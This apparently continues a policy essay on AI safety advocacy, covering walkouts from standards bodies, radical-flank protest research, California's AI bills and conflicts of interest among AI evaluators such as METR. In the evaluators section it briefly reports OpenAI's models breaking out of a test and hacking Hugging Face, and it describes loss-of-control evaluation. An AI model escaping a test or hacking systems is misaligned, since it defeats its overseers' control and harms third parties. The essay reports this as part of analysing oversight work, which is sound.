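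Mayer had given his grounds for leaving in June, when he wrote that the members should agree to disagree if they had no consensus by the end of July. After that deadline passed, he wrote in *Resignation from the Tracking Protection Working Group* (Mayer, 2013) that he could no longer justify the time and travel. By his count, the group had held 10 in-person meetings and 78 conference calls, exchanged 7,148 emails and fallen 18 months behind schedule. At least 23 disputed issues were still open, and he complained that the chairs could set aside any deadline or decision-making rule. A fellow member replied that this was the wrong time to leave, because the chairs' rejection of the DAA's proposal was the biggest step towards agreement in two years.

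The DAA left seven weeks later. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), quoted Mayer's phrase "the absence of process" to show that people on all sides had given up. He announced that the DAA would start its own forum and urged W3C not to revive the group. Mastria blamed Peter Swire, the former co-chair, who replied that the DAA was using his actions as its "most convenient excuse" (quoted in Hobaugh's 2013 email).

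The group carried on without either of them. According to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), the signal became a candidate standard in August 2015, and all the major browsers eventually offered a setting to send it. But too few websites and advertisers used it. In January 2019, W3C announced that the group had closed because "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019).

California later adopted regulations that require businesses to honour such a browser signal, which tells them not to sell or share a person's data. McDonald Hopkins' *California enacts first-in-the-nation browser opt-out requirements* describes the enforcement, including a 2022 case against the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a $1.35 million fine in 2025 for Tractor Supply, a chain of farm shops. A law summarised in Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025) will also require browsers to offer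 an easy-to-find setting for the signal from 1 January 2027. The governor had vetoed a similar bill the year before the law passed, according to EPIC's *California Enacts Privacy Law Allowing Residents to Protect Their Personal Data Online* (2025). The law still gives users less than Mayer wanted, because websites can still collect data about their own visitors.

### The facial recognition talks

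In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, brought companies, trade associations and privacy groups together to write a code of conduct for commercial use of facial recognition. The law firm Mintz (2015) described the planned code as voluntary but enforceable, presumably because US regulators can punish a company that breaks a public promise to its customers.

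The NTIA could arrange meetings, but it couldn't make any company adopt the resulting code. The privacy groups had even less power. They could offer arguments and let the NTIA say that consumer advocates had helped write the code.

The privacy advocates wanted companies to get people's consent before identifying them by their faces, at least in many situations. At a minimum, they thought, a person should be able to walk down a public street without an unknown company tracking them and identifying them by name. According to EFF's *Privacy Advocates Statement on NTIA Facial Recognition Process* (2015), they couldn't get agreement even on that, and the industry participants couldn't agree on any concrete situation in which a company should need consent.

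All the privacy advocates who had taken part throughout left together on 16 June 2015, after 16 months. The nine signatories came from groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Consumer Federation of America and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Grant (2015) explained in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* that companies had no incentive to accept anything that might constrain their business. Another signatory, Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, put more of the blame on the trade associations. He told Computerworld that most leading companies already left facial recognition off unless customers turned it on, partly because of state laws. The associations were holding out for weaker rules than many of their members followed.

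The NTIA was disappointed but continued the talks, according to Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*. A year later, the remaining participants produced "best practice recommendations". Several of the groups that had left responded in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016) that the document didn't deserve that name and that it confirmed they had been right to leave. Leaving had kept their names off the recommendations, but it hadn't stopped the document from being produced or secured the consent rule they wanted.

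An older Illinois law did much more. Since 2008, it has required companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and people can sue companies that don't. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case in a deal a court approved in 2021. But most Americans live in states without a law this strong, so the Illinois law is a poor replacement for a national rule.

### Copy protection on the web

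In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) took on Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard way for browsers to work with the software that unlocks copy-protected video, such as films on Netflix. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected mainly because of the laws that protect such software. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids people to bypass copy protection, even for an otherwise legal purpose, so a researcher who looked for security flaws in the unlocking software could face a lawsuit.

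W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, ruled on members' objections, and members could appeal his decisions to a vote. But neither he nor the members could keep copy protection off the web. In W3C's *On EME in HTML5* (2017), Berners-Lee wrote that W3C "does not have any power to forbid anything". According to Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"*, the major browsers had already implemented Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) by 2016, before W3C approved it.

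EFF offered a compromise modelled on W3C's patent policy, which already required members to promise not to sue anyone over patents needed to implement a W3C standard. Under the proposed covenant, companies that worked on EME would also promise not to use anti-circumvention law against security researchers or people who built compatible software. They could still sue over actual copyright infringement. In return, EFF would stop opposing the standard. EFF also tried to block the renewal of the EME working group unless the group's charter included the promise.

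W3C said it spent several months on the proposal and that a large majority of members rejected it, but EFF (2017) claimed that nobody had properly put the question to the members. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right because the members' discussions were confidential.

In July 2017 Berners-Lee overruled the objections. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) recommends that companies not use these laws against researchers, but the recommendation isn't binding. EFF appealed and lost. W3C reported that 108 members voted to publish the standard, 57 voted against and 20 abstained. EFF resigned from W3C in September. Its representative, Cory Doctorow, told Gizmodo that EFF saw no use in spending donors' money and its limited time on a process in which the other side hadn't acted in good faith.

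EME's critics achieved some improvements during their years inside W3C. In *Reflections on the EME debate*, W3C's chief executive credited them with improving the standard's security, privacy and accessibility. He had an obvious reason to defend the process, but some changes are easy to check. For example, the editors put the limits on the unlocking software in one place, including a ban on its contacting the network by itself, so that developers could find them more easily. The critics got clearer technical requirements but not the legal promise.

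EFF kept fighting the law in court through a case it had started in 2016, while it was still a member. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024) reports that an appeals court rejected the broadest claims in August 2024. By then, the Librarian of Congress had exempted the security research of one plaintiff, a computer science professor. Some researchers have therefore gained part of the protection EFF wanted. But such exemptions apply only in the United States, and the government reconsiders them every three years.

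### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others set up the Partnership on AI in 2016. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Civil society was therefore much better represented than on most committees that write AI standards. But the partnership's staff wrote papers and recommendations, not binding rules, so companies could ignore them.

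Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, had joined about a year earlier. It hoped to change how companies behaved, and it supported a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. Amazon and Microsoft were well-known sellers of facial recognition. The partnership had published educational material on the technology but took no position on whether anyone should use it.

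Access Now resigned from the partnership on 13 October 2020. In its letter, it complained of an "increasingly smaller role for civil society" and wrote that it hadn't seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes. It recognised that the partnership's publications could never match its own position on a ban. More governments were considering bans, and it preferred to spend its time on those.

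The partnership's director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that members had started to make small changes. She cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a challenge to detect deepfakes, but wouldn't name the companies in some of her other examples. The ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF all stayed, although they had led or supported facial recognition bans elsewhere. The resignation had no visible effect on the partnership's policy.

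The EU's AI Act later restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places, which is part of what Access Now wanted. Access Now had another way to influence that law, since one of its staff sat on the Commission's expert group. It had joined that group before joining the partnership, so it could take part in both.

### Who could do without whom

| Who left | Did the body need its agreement? | Other venues | What happened next |
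|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer, 2013 | No | Browser makers, state law | The group continued for over five years |
| The advertisers, 2013 | Not to write the standard, but to make it work | Their own forum | Browsers sent the signal and few companies obeyed it |
| Privacy groups, 2015 | Only to show that consumers were represented | State laws and courts | The talks produced a document without them |
| EFF, 2017 | No, it had lost the vote | Courts and legislatures | The standard stayed in place |
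| Access Now, 2020 | No | Governments considering bans | The partnership continued |

All of them explained their reasons in public, so the cases can't show whether a public exit works better than a quiet one. Explaining an exit publicly does carry a risk, since the advertisers used Mayer's letter to argue for closing a project he still believed in.

None of these departures visibly got the group what it had asked for. The advertisers came closest, because Do Not Track was useless without their cooperation. But their power came from being able to ignore the signal, which they could have done without leaving. A small safety organisation usually has no comparable power. If it leaves a committee on AI testing, the companies can still write the standard and follow it.

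An organisation that leaves can still refuse to let the committee use its name. Such a refusal matters most to a body that claims to represent everyone. Bedoya argued that the NTIA could no longer call its talks "multistakeholder" without consumer groups. The NTIA evidently preferred a less credible document to none, but it might have chosen differently if a law had required consumer groups to agree.

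The size of the demand also matters. Dignum and Floridi wanted the expert group to cut a passage about distant risks, which required little of the other members. The privacy groups wanted companies to give up a profitable use of people's faces, and EFF wanted companies to give up a legal weapon. Few companies would give up either to keep a non-profit on a committee.

The companies EFF opposed could also leave W3C more easily than EFF could. If W3C had insisted on the covenant, the video companies and browser makers could probably have agreed on a private system instead. Berners-Lee worried about pushing people away from the web, and he thought users were safer with EME than with the alternatives. W3C could publish the standard without EFF but would have had trouble replacing the browser makers.

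### If they had stayed

Do Not Track would probably have failed even if Mayer had stayed. The members still disagreed about what data websites could collect, and advertisers could ignore any rule they disliked. Mayer's resignation probably didn't drive the DAA out. The DAA had been complaining to W3C since October 2012, and the chairs had rejected its proposal two weeks before he left. The Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, stayed after Mayer resigned and was still a member when the DAA left, but it didn't get a standard that advertisers would obey.

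The privacy groups may have lost more by walking out of the NTIA process. An industry group told AFP that agreement still seemed possible on transparency, notice, data security and users' control over sharing their facial data with strangers. Consumer groups might have improved those parts of the document if they had stayed. But they would have had to endorse a text that didn't require consent, and companies could have ignored the improvements anyway. Leaving was reasonable if they thought their support would make such a text look adequate, but harder to justify if they thought a modest code was better than none.

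EFF had already lost the final vote on EME when it resigned, so it gave up little influence over that standard. But it gave up its say in W3C's later standards, some of which might have affected its causes more than copy protection did. W3C's *Current Members & Testimonials* still lists the Center for Democracy & Technology, whose representative had joined the NTIA walkout, as a member. Access Now gave up less, because the partnership didn't write binding rules and Access Now no longer expected it to change.

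Four cases are too few to show how often leaving works. They are famous because the groups left publicly and explained why, often after losing the argument. If a member quietly threatens to resign and the chair concedes, outsiders may never hear about it, so these cases could make threats to leave look less effective than they are.

The cases also involve many of the same people and groups. Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy & Technology was an editor of the document on how websites should respond to Do Not Track, and later signed the NTIA statement. Jeff Chester and John Simpson, from two other groups in the tracking talks, signed it too. EFF took part in the NTIA walkout, left W3C and was a member of the Partnership on AI. Because these people and groups may have learned from one another or made the same mistakes, the four cases are weaker evidence than four independent ones would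 be.

In all four cases, companies could also choose whether to follow the result. A threat to leave might work better in JTC 21, where the Commission has to approve the result before companies get legal benefits from following it. A group that resigned over a missing safety requirement could give the Commission a reason to examine the omission more carefully.

### Using another venue

Later laws succeeded where the talks had failed mainly because companies had to comply. A website that ignores California's signal can be fined, even if advertisers dispute the meaning of "tracking". But it isn't clear that the departures caused these laws. California's new browser law came twelve years after Mayer resigned, and the Illinois law was already in force when the NTIA talks began.

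Browser makers offered another way to bypass the advertisers, because they can block tracking without a website's cooperation. Mayer had already proposed that Firefox block third-party cookies by default. These are small files that let advertisers follow people between sites. AdExchanger's *Jonathan Mayer to Do Not Track Working Group* (2013) reported that after resigning he planned to concentrate on the Cookie Clearinghouse, a project by Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and a Stanford research centre to list which sites could set cookies. Firefox began blocking known tracking cookies by default in 2019, but by then there were many other reasons to do so, and it is hard to say how much his resignation had helped.

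A group can sometimes use a second body without leaving the first. EFF sued over copy protection a year before it left W3C, and Mayer was already working with Mozilla while he negotiated over Do Not Track. Leaving helps mainly when staff time is short or when membership limits what the group can say. An AI safety organisation considering leaving a standards committee could first approach a legislator or regulator about the clause it wants. If one of them is interested, the organisation can take its evidence there when it resigns. Otherwise, resigning will save some staff time but probably won't get the clause into any rule.

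## Does outside pressure help or hurt those negotiating inside?

An AI safety research group could keep its seat on a committee while a separate group campaigned against the companies that sit there. People who favour dividing the work this way hope that the campaigners will make the researchers look reasonable, and that the companies will concede more to avoid something worse. But the companies might blame the researchers for the campaign and stop listening to them.

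### Access and influence

According to *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups*, by Marsh, Toke and colleagues, Wyn Grant introduced the distinction between insider and outsider groups in 1978. Officials regard insider groups as legitimate and consult them regularly. Outsider groups either can't get this treatment or don't want it.

Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin (1994), in *Interest Groups and Public Policy*, objected that people were using "insider" and "outsider" to describe both a group's strategy and its status. A group chooses its own strategy, but its status depends largely on officials. A small safety organisation can write careful technical papers, avoid criticising anyone and still never hear back from a ministry. Maloney et al. found that British officials consulted many groups but gave privileged status to relatively few.

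Fraussen, Beyers and Donas found a similar divide in Flanders. In *The Expanding Core and Varying Degrees of Insiderness*, they measured how widely each interest group was represented on the government's advisory councils. The government had let in many kinds of group, but business associations and other traditional economic interests dominated the inner circle.

Even groups with good access to policymakers may achieve little. In *Inclusion without Influence*, Dür and De Bièvre (2007) surveyed NGOs and business groups about EU trade policy and studied two disputes in detail, including one over access to medicines in developing countries. The NGOs had gained access to policymakers but largely failed to change the results. Dür and De Bièvre argue that this was because the NGOs could do little to hurt or help politicians' chances of re-election.

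If they are right, a safety organisation with a seat might gain from somebody else's campaign, because politicians care about voters' anger. Many groups run their own campaigns. Binderkrantz (2005), in *Interest Group Strategies*, surveyed all the national interest groups in Denmark and found that most combined direct contact with officials or members of parliament with activities such as media campaigns. Groups that did more of one tended to do more of the other. Campaigning wasn't just a last resort for groups that officials ignored, and it evidently didn't shut most groups out, although a survey of this kind can't show whether it reduced their influence.

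### What a company would pay to end a campaign

Outside pressure can help a negotiator by making a company more worried about what will happen without a deal. Suppose a strict law would cost a developer $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing. The developer should be willing to accept a compromise that costs up to $30 million if the compromise would remove that risk. If a campaign raises the chance to 50%, that limit rises to $50 million, so the negotiator can get more without making a better argument.

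But the compromise has to reduce the pressure. If the campaigners would carry on regardless, and accepting the compromise only cut the chance of the strict law from 50% to 40%, the deal would be worth just $10 million to the developer. A negotiator who doesn't control the campaigners can't promise that they will stop. EFF could at least offer to drop the opposition to copy protection at W3C, because that opposition was its own. Two separate organisations would find such an offer much harder to make, so dividing the work has a drawback even when both do their jobs well.

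### Experiments on the radical flank

Outside pressure might also affect negotiations by changing public opinion. A "radical flank" is a group whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of others in the same movement. It may make a moderate group look sensible by comparison, or make people dislike the whole movement.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with Americans. In the first, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. The researchers randomly varied the first group's demands and tactics. It wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, poured animal blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description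 of a second, moderate group.

The second experiment had 1,656 participants and used climate groups. The radical version of the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The first group's radical demand was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and its moderate demand was to phase them out of cars and buildings over 15 years.

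| Support for the moderate group | When the other group used moderate tactics | When it used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, 7-point scale | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate, 100-point scale | 69.31 | 73.15 |

Both differences are about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small. A typical participant who had read about radical tactics would rank at around the 56th percentile of those who hadn't. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by almost a full point, about four times what the moderate group gained.

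Radical demands didn't significantly increase support for the moderate group in either experiment, though they badly hurt the group that made them. Groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI models, mostly combine a radical demand with lawful protest, so this evidence suggests that a call for a pause wouldn't make a request for outside testing more popular. Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, is closer to the groups in the experiments, though far less violent.

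Simpson and colleagues note that their design may favour a positive result because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes the contrast more obvious than it would be over months of news. The researchers also expect the benefit to shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that the two groups are really one.

### Later results

Other researchers have since found the effect in some places and not others. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) report one experiment in Britain and one in the United States. The British experiment involved 485 people and a dispute over university catering, and the moderates gained support when the radicals turned violent. The American experiment involved 455 people and a campaign against fracking, and the main result was that the radicals lost support relative to the moderates.

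Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. The study avoids the artificial setting of an experiment, but something else could have made people pay attention to both groups.

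*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports the largest experiment, in which a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens saw different kinds of protest. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and didn't help a more moderate group. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff had also found that extreme protests damaged the movement's central cause in five of six experiments.

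*Worth the Risk* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025), a study in Germany, found neither a benefit nor much harm from disruptive protest. Its 1,698 participants rated a climate protest at 8.0 out of 11 if it took place in a park and 5.9 if it blocked the street. Support for the protesters' demands and feelings towards other climate activists were about the same in both cases. However, the sample was not representative, and many participants probably already had firm opinions about road blockades.

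*They're going too far* reports an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people that may explain some of the disagreement. In the experiment, a radical flank increased support for moderates only when the moderates distanced themselves from its actions instead of endorsing them. In a 2025 review, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, Chamberlain and Madsen found both helpful and harmful effects and thought harm more likely when the radicals use violence.

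None of these studies measured what happens in a negotiation, and their participants were members of the public. A company's delegate on a standards committee already knows the safety researcher she is negotiating with, and probably doesn't need the contrast with Stop AI to see that researcher as a moderate. The flank effect is therefore more relevant to a bill that voters notice than to a technical clause.

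### Two California bills

California's legislature considered a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and a weaker one in 2025. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode, sponsored the first bill, SB 1047. In California, a bill's sponsors are organisations that help to develop it and lobby for it.

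OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic also "publicly opposed" the bill and later endorsed a "far weaker" one. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic said it didn't support the bill in its current form but would if legislators amended it. It objected to a proposed new state agency and to enforcement before any harm had occurred. In August, legislators removed the agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic wasn't certain of this. "Opposed" is therefore a fair description of Anthropic's position in July but not in August, when it gave the bill lukewarm support without formally endorsing it.

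Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, not by how risky their uses were. He also asked a group of academic experts for advice, and in their final report, in June 2025, they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In July, Wiener added transparency and incident-reporting requirements to SB 53, which already protected whistleblowers. Encode and Economic Security Action California sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

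| | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53, as Newsom signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers must publish and follow one, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Large developers must publish and follow one |
| Dangerous models | Developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No requirement |
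| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them at a late stage. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, before the final votes. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed European or federal arrangements. After he signed the bill, OpenAI and Meta responded favourably.

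Supporters of outside pressure could say that the fight over SB 1047 made SB 53 look moderate, and the documents partly support this. Newsom announced the experts' work when he vetoed SB 1047, and their report shaped SB 53, which probably wouldn't have existed in this form without the earlier bill. It is much less clear that asking for more in 2024 produced a stronger law in 2025 than a modest bill would have. SB 53 left out most of what SB 1047 would have added to existing company practice.

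Companies also had other reasons to accept SB 53. Several had already committed to similar work by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Congress had considered blocking state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that proposal from a budget bill. Companies that expected some state law anyway had good reason to prefer a mild one.

The case is also a poor test of dividing the work between organisations, since two of the three sponsors were the same both times. It looks more like a case of a negotiator asking for a lot, failing and coming back with a smaller request. The smaller law may still help with later ones. According to Lansing, Anthropic was promoting a federal bill in October 2026 that would let the government block a model at imminent risk of killing "more than 50 people". SB 53 uses the same number in its definition of catastrophic risk.

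### Subpoenas and election money

Encode had three full-time employees while it was working on SB 53. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin described this in a public post that October. OpenAI issued the subpoena as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business. OpenAI requested Encode's communications about Musk, but also private messages about SB 53, which was still before the legislature.

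Calvin saw this as an attempt to intimidate critics and said that Musk didn't fund Encode. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a legal brief supporting Musk's side, so it was reasonable to ask who funded Encode and whether it was coordinating with him. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the affair didn't seem great.

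Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about funding better than it does those about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's case. OpenAI could have had a legitimate reason to send the subpoena and still have asked for too much. NBC News reported that at least seven non-profits had received subpoenas. OpenAI asked the Midas Project, a small watchdog, to identify everyone it had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. Such requests can hurt a group that both campaigns and negotiates, because officials and whistleblowers may stop confiding in it if they think a company could read their messages.

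In the 2026 elections, opponents of state AI laws also campaigned against the politicians who wrote them. Leading the Future, a political fund whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million. Its first public target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law similar to SB 53 and was running for Congress. Some of the advertisements against him criticised his former job at the software company Palantir and didn't mention AI safety. Bores used the attacks to raise money for his own campaign. But a legislator less interested in AI might decide that a safety bill isn't worth the trouble, and a safety organisation would then have nobody to negotiate with.

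Safety advocates had large donors too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards. In its share-sale filing, which Lansing quotes, Anthropic told investors that its political activity could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". President Trump had called the company an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Yet Amodei attended Trump's AI summit in September and had a private dinner with him beforehand. Anthropic could criticise the administration's policy and keep its access because the government needs to talk to a leading developer, but an organisation with eight staff can't count on the same access.

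### One organisation or two

An organisation can negotiate and campaign at once, as most Danish groups did. Encode helped to write SB 53 and campaigned for it in public. Doing both is easier with a bill than on a standards committee with confidential drafts. Having different staff negotiate and criticise helps on such a committee, but the companies will still know that both work for the same organisation.

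Two organisations can separate campaigning from negotiating more clearly than one can, but the negotiator may still upset its allies. *The Logic of Brokerage* (2025), based on a survey of about 2,000 interest groups in seven European countries, argues that groups which mediate between opposing sides can gain lasting insider status but risk damaging their reputation and alienating their members. Campaigners may see a safety group that talks to companies every month as a traitor, even if it gets better rules.

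Insiders and outsiders can also be openly friendly. In *Pressure Groups* (2005), Grant describes growing cooperation between Britain's National Farmers' Union, a long-established insider, and Farmers for Action, which used direct action. *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy* (Policy & Politics, 2023) reports that in climate policy, a group's strategy depends partly on whom it works with and whose beliefs it shares. Groups that cooperate may therefore grow more alike, which would make their division of labour harder to maintain.

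Many safety organisations share a large donor, and opponents are likely to treat two that do as one. None of the flank experiments tested this, but Simpson and colleagues' warning about linked groups would apply, and OpenAI's subpoenas show that companies look for such links. The organisations would do better to disclose the donor themselves, keep separate boards and staff, and let each decide when to compromise. The negotiator should criticise the campaigners only when it disagrees with them. The Austrian results suggest that distancing is useful, but the negotiator would probably lose the trust of both the companies and the public if a leaked email showed that the two organisations had planned their disagreement.

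## Do ties to AI companies bias independent evaluators?

Opponents can embarrass a campaign group by finding a shared donor. That discovery is more serious for an evaluator that has worked inside an AI company, because outsiders mostly have to trust its account of what it saw. Nobody has yet shown that ties to AI companies changed an evaluator's findings. But the conditions that biased auditors in other industries also exist in AI, and AI evaluation lacks most of the remedies that worked in those industries.

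The best-documented case is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR needs AI companies' permission to examine unreleased models, and it also advises public bodies that regulate or test those companies.

### Advising governments and testing companies

The European AI Office pays METR under a contract to help with methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR also lists itself as a member of NIST's AI consortium and works with Britain's AI Security Institute, which is one of its funders. It commented on two US government drafts about AI risk in 2024 and submitted written testimony to the Senate in September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

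These roles could spread any bias METR had. If friendly relations with developers led METR to underrate a risk, the AI Office might adopt the same view without having any contact with developers itself. This would work much like information capture, except that the source would look independent.

Advisers can also gain from the rules they advise on. The EU's Code of Practice requires outside testing by qualified evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what evaluators' qualifications and independence should involve. METR's contract is about loss of control, not how to define a qualified, independent evaluator. But any evaluator close to the office would benefit from a definition that it already met and its competitors didn't.

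METR also helped invent the kind of policy it now assesses. It developed an early version of the idea that companies should add safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers adopted policies based on it. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it was still helping companies with these policies. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and refusing the companies' money doesn't remove it, because people tend to go easier on a system they helped design.

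### Direct payment

METR has never accepted funding from an AI company, and it can't take donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. In an earlier fundraising post, it was open to donations from these employees, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding. It can now afford to refuse these donations, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026.

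The companies do give METR free tokens, the units in which they charge customers for using their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argues that an organisation can't accept tokens worth millions of dollars and call itself financially independent. The criticism is fair, but tokens are a weaker tie than cash. METR can't pay salaries with them, and it could probably buy much of the same access to released models with its current income. It couldn't buy access to unreleased models or a company's internal records.

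Accenture, a large consultancy, is a much clearer case of an evaluator being paid by the company it evaluates. In September 2026 Anthropic chose it as an embedded evaluator, one with continuing access inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better.

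Anthropic and Accenture already had other business together before the evaluation contract. In December 2025 they announced a joint group to help large companies use Claude, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on it. A harsh evaluation could therefore put that business at risk as well as the contract. Nobody has shown that Accenture has softened any findings, and its evaluation work has hardly started. But if METR and Accenture examined the same safeguard and disagreed, readers would have good reason to give METR's view more weight.

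### From AI shares to evaluators' budgets

An evaluator can refuse money from every AI company and still rely on donors who own shares in one. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, according to the company's announcement. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and METR thanks donors who gave on the fund's recommendation. So an early investor in Anthropic has probably helped fund one of its evaluators. The money need not have come from Anthropic shares, because Tallinn was rich long before the company existed.

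A less direct tie runs through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have also invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's grant records show that it gave about $1.5 million in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project before becoming a separate organisation at the end of 2023. METR seems to have mostly cut this tie since. But Gyges reports that METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at RAND, a US research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

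Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

METR's ties to AI companies are fairly typical. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the links around the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if an evaluator with a similar history were assessing oil companies.

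Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have already moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles. This would stop a donor from profiting personally when the shares rise, but the charity's budget could still depend on the share price. Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion of an AI company's shares and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. If an alarming report reduced the share price by 2%, the foundation would lose $20 million, or four years of the grant.

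The foundation might welcome the report anyway. Many of these donors fund evaluation because they fear what AI could do, and that fear could just as easily push an evaluator towards exaggerating a risk. No public evidence shows a donor trying to change one of METR's findings in either direction. METR names many of its donors, but readers looking for conflicts would have to find out for themselves which donors own shares in which companies.

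### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

Staff ties are more common than financial ones and harder to avoid, and cultural capture usually develops where they exist. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from AI companies. Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it were held to accountants' independence rules.

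METR has a reason to hire people with ties to AI companies. The companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR wants researchers who could otherwise work at those companies, and it has to compete with the companies' salaries to hire them. Many of its staff could therefore earn much more by moving to a company they had evaluated.

Friends inside a company can also make an evaluator better informed. An engineer may tell a former colleague over lunch that a safety test is useless, but wouldn't say so in an email to a stranger. But the same friendship could make the evaluator reluctant to embarrass the engineer's team in a public report.

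Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend three remedies from older industries: evaluators could rotate between assignments, disclose their ties, and wait before joining a company they had assessed or one of its competitors. But rotation means that each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and a waiting period makes it harder to recruit people. Charnock and colleagues think a complete ban on anyone with past ties would be a mistake because there are too few experts.

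### Access that a company can withdraw

METR's closest relationship with a company began on 15 October 2026, when Anthropic announced it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information from their reports but can't veto their conclusions.

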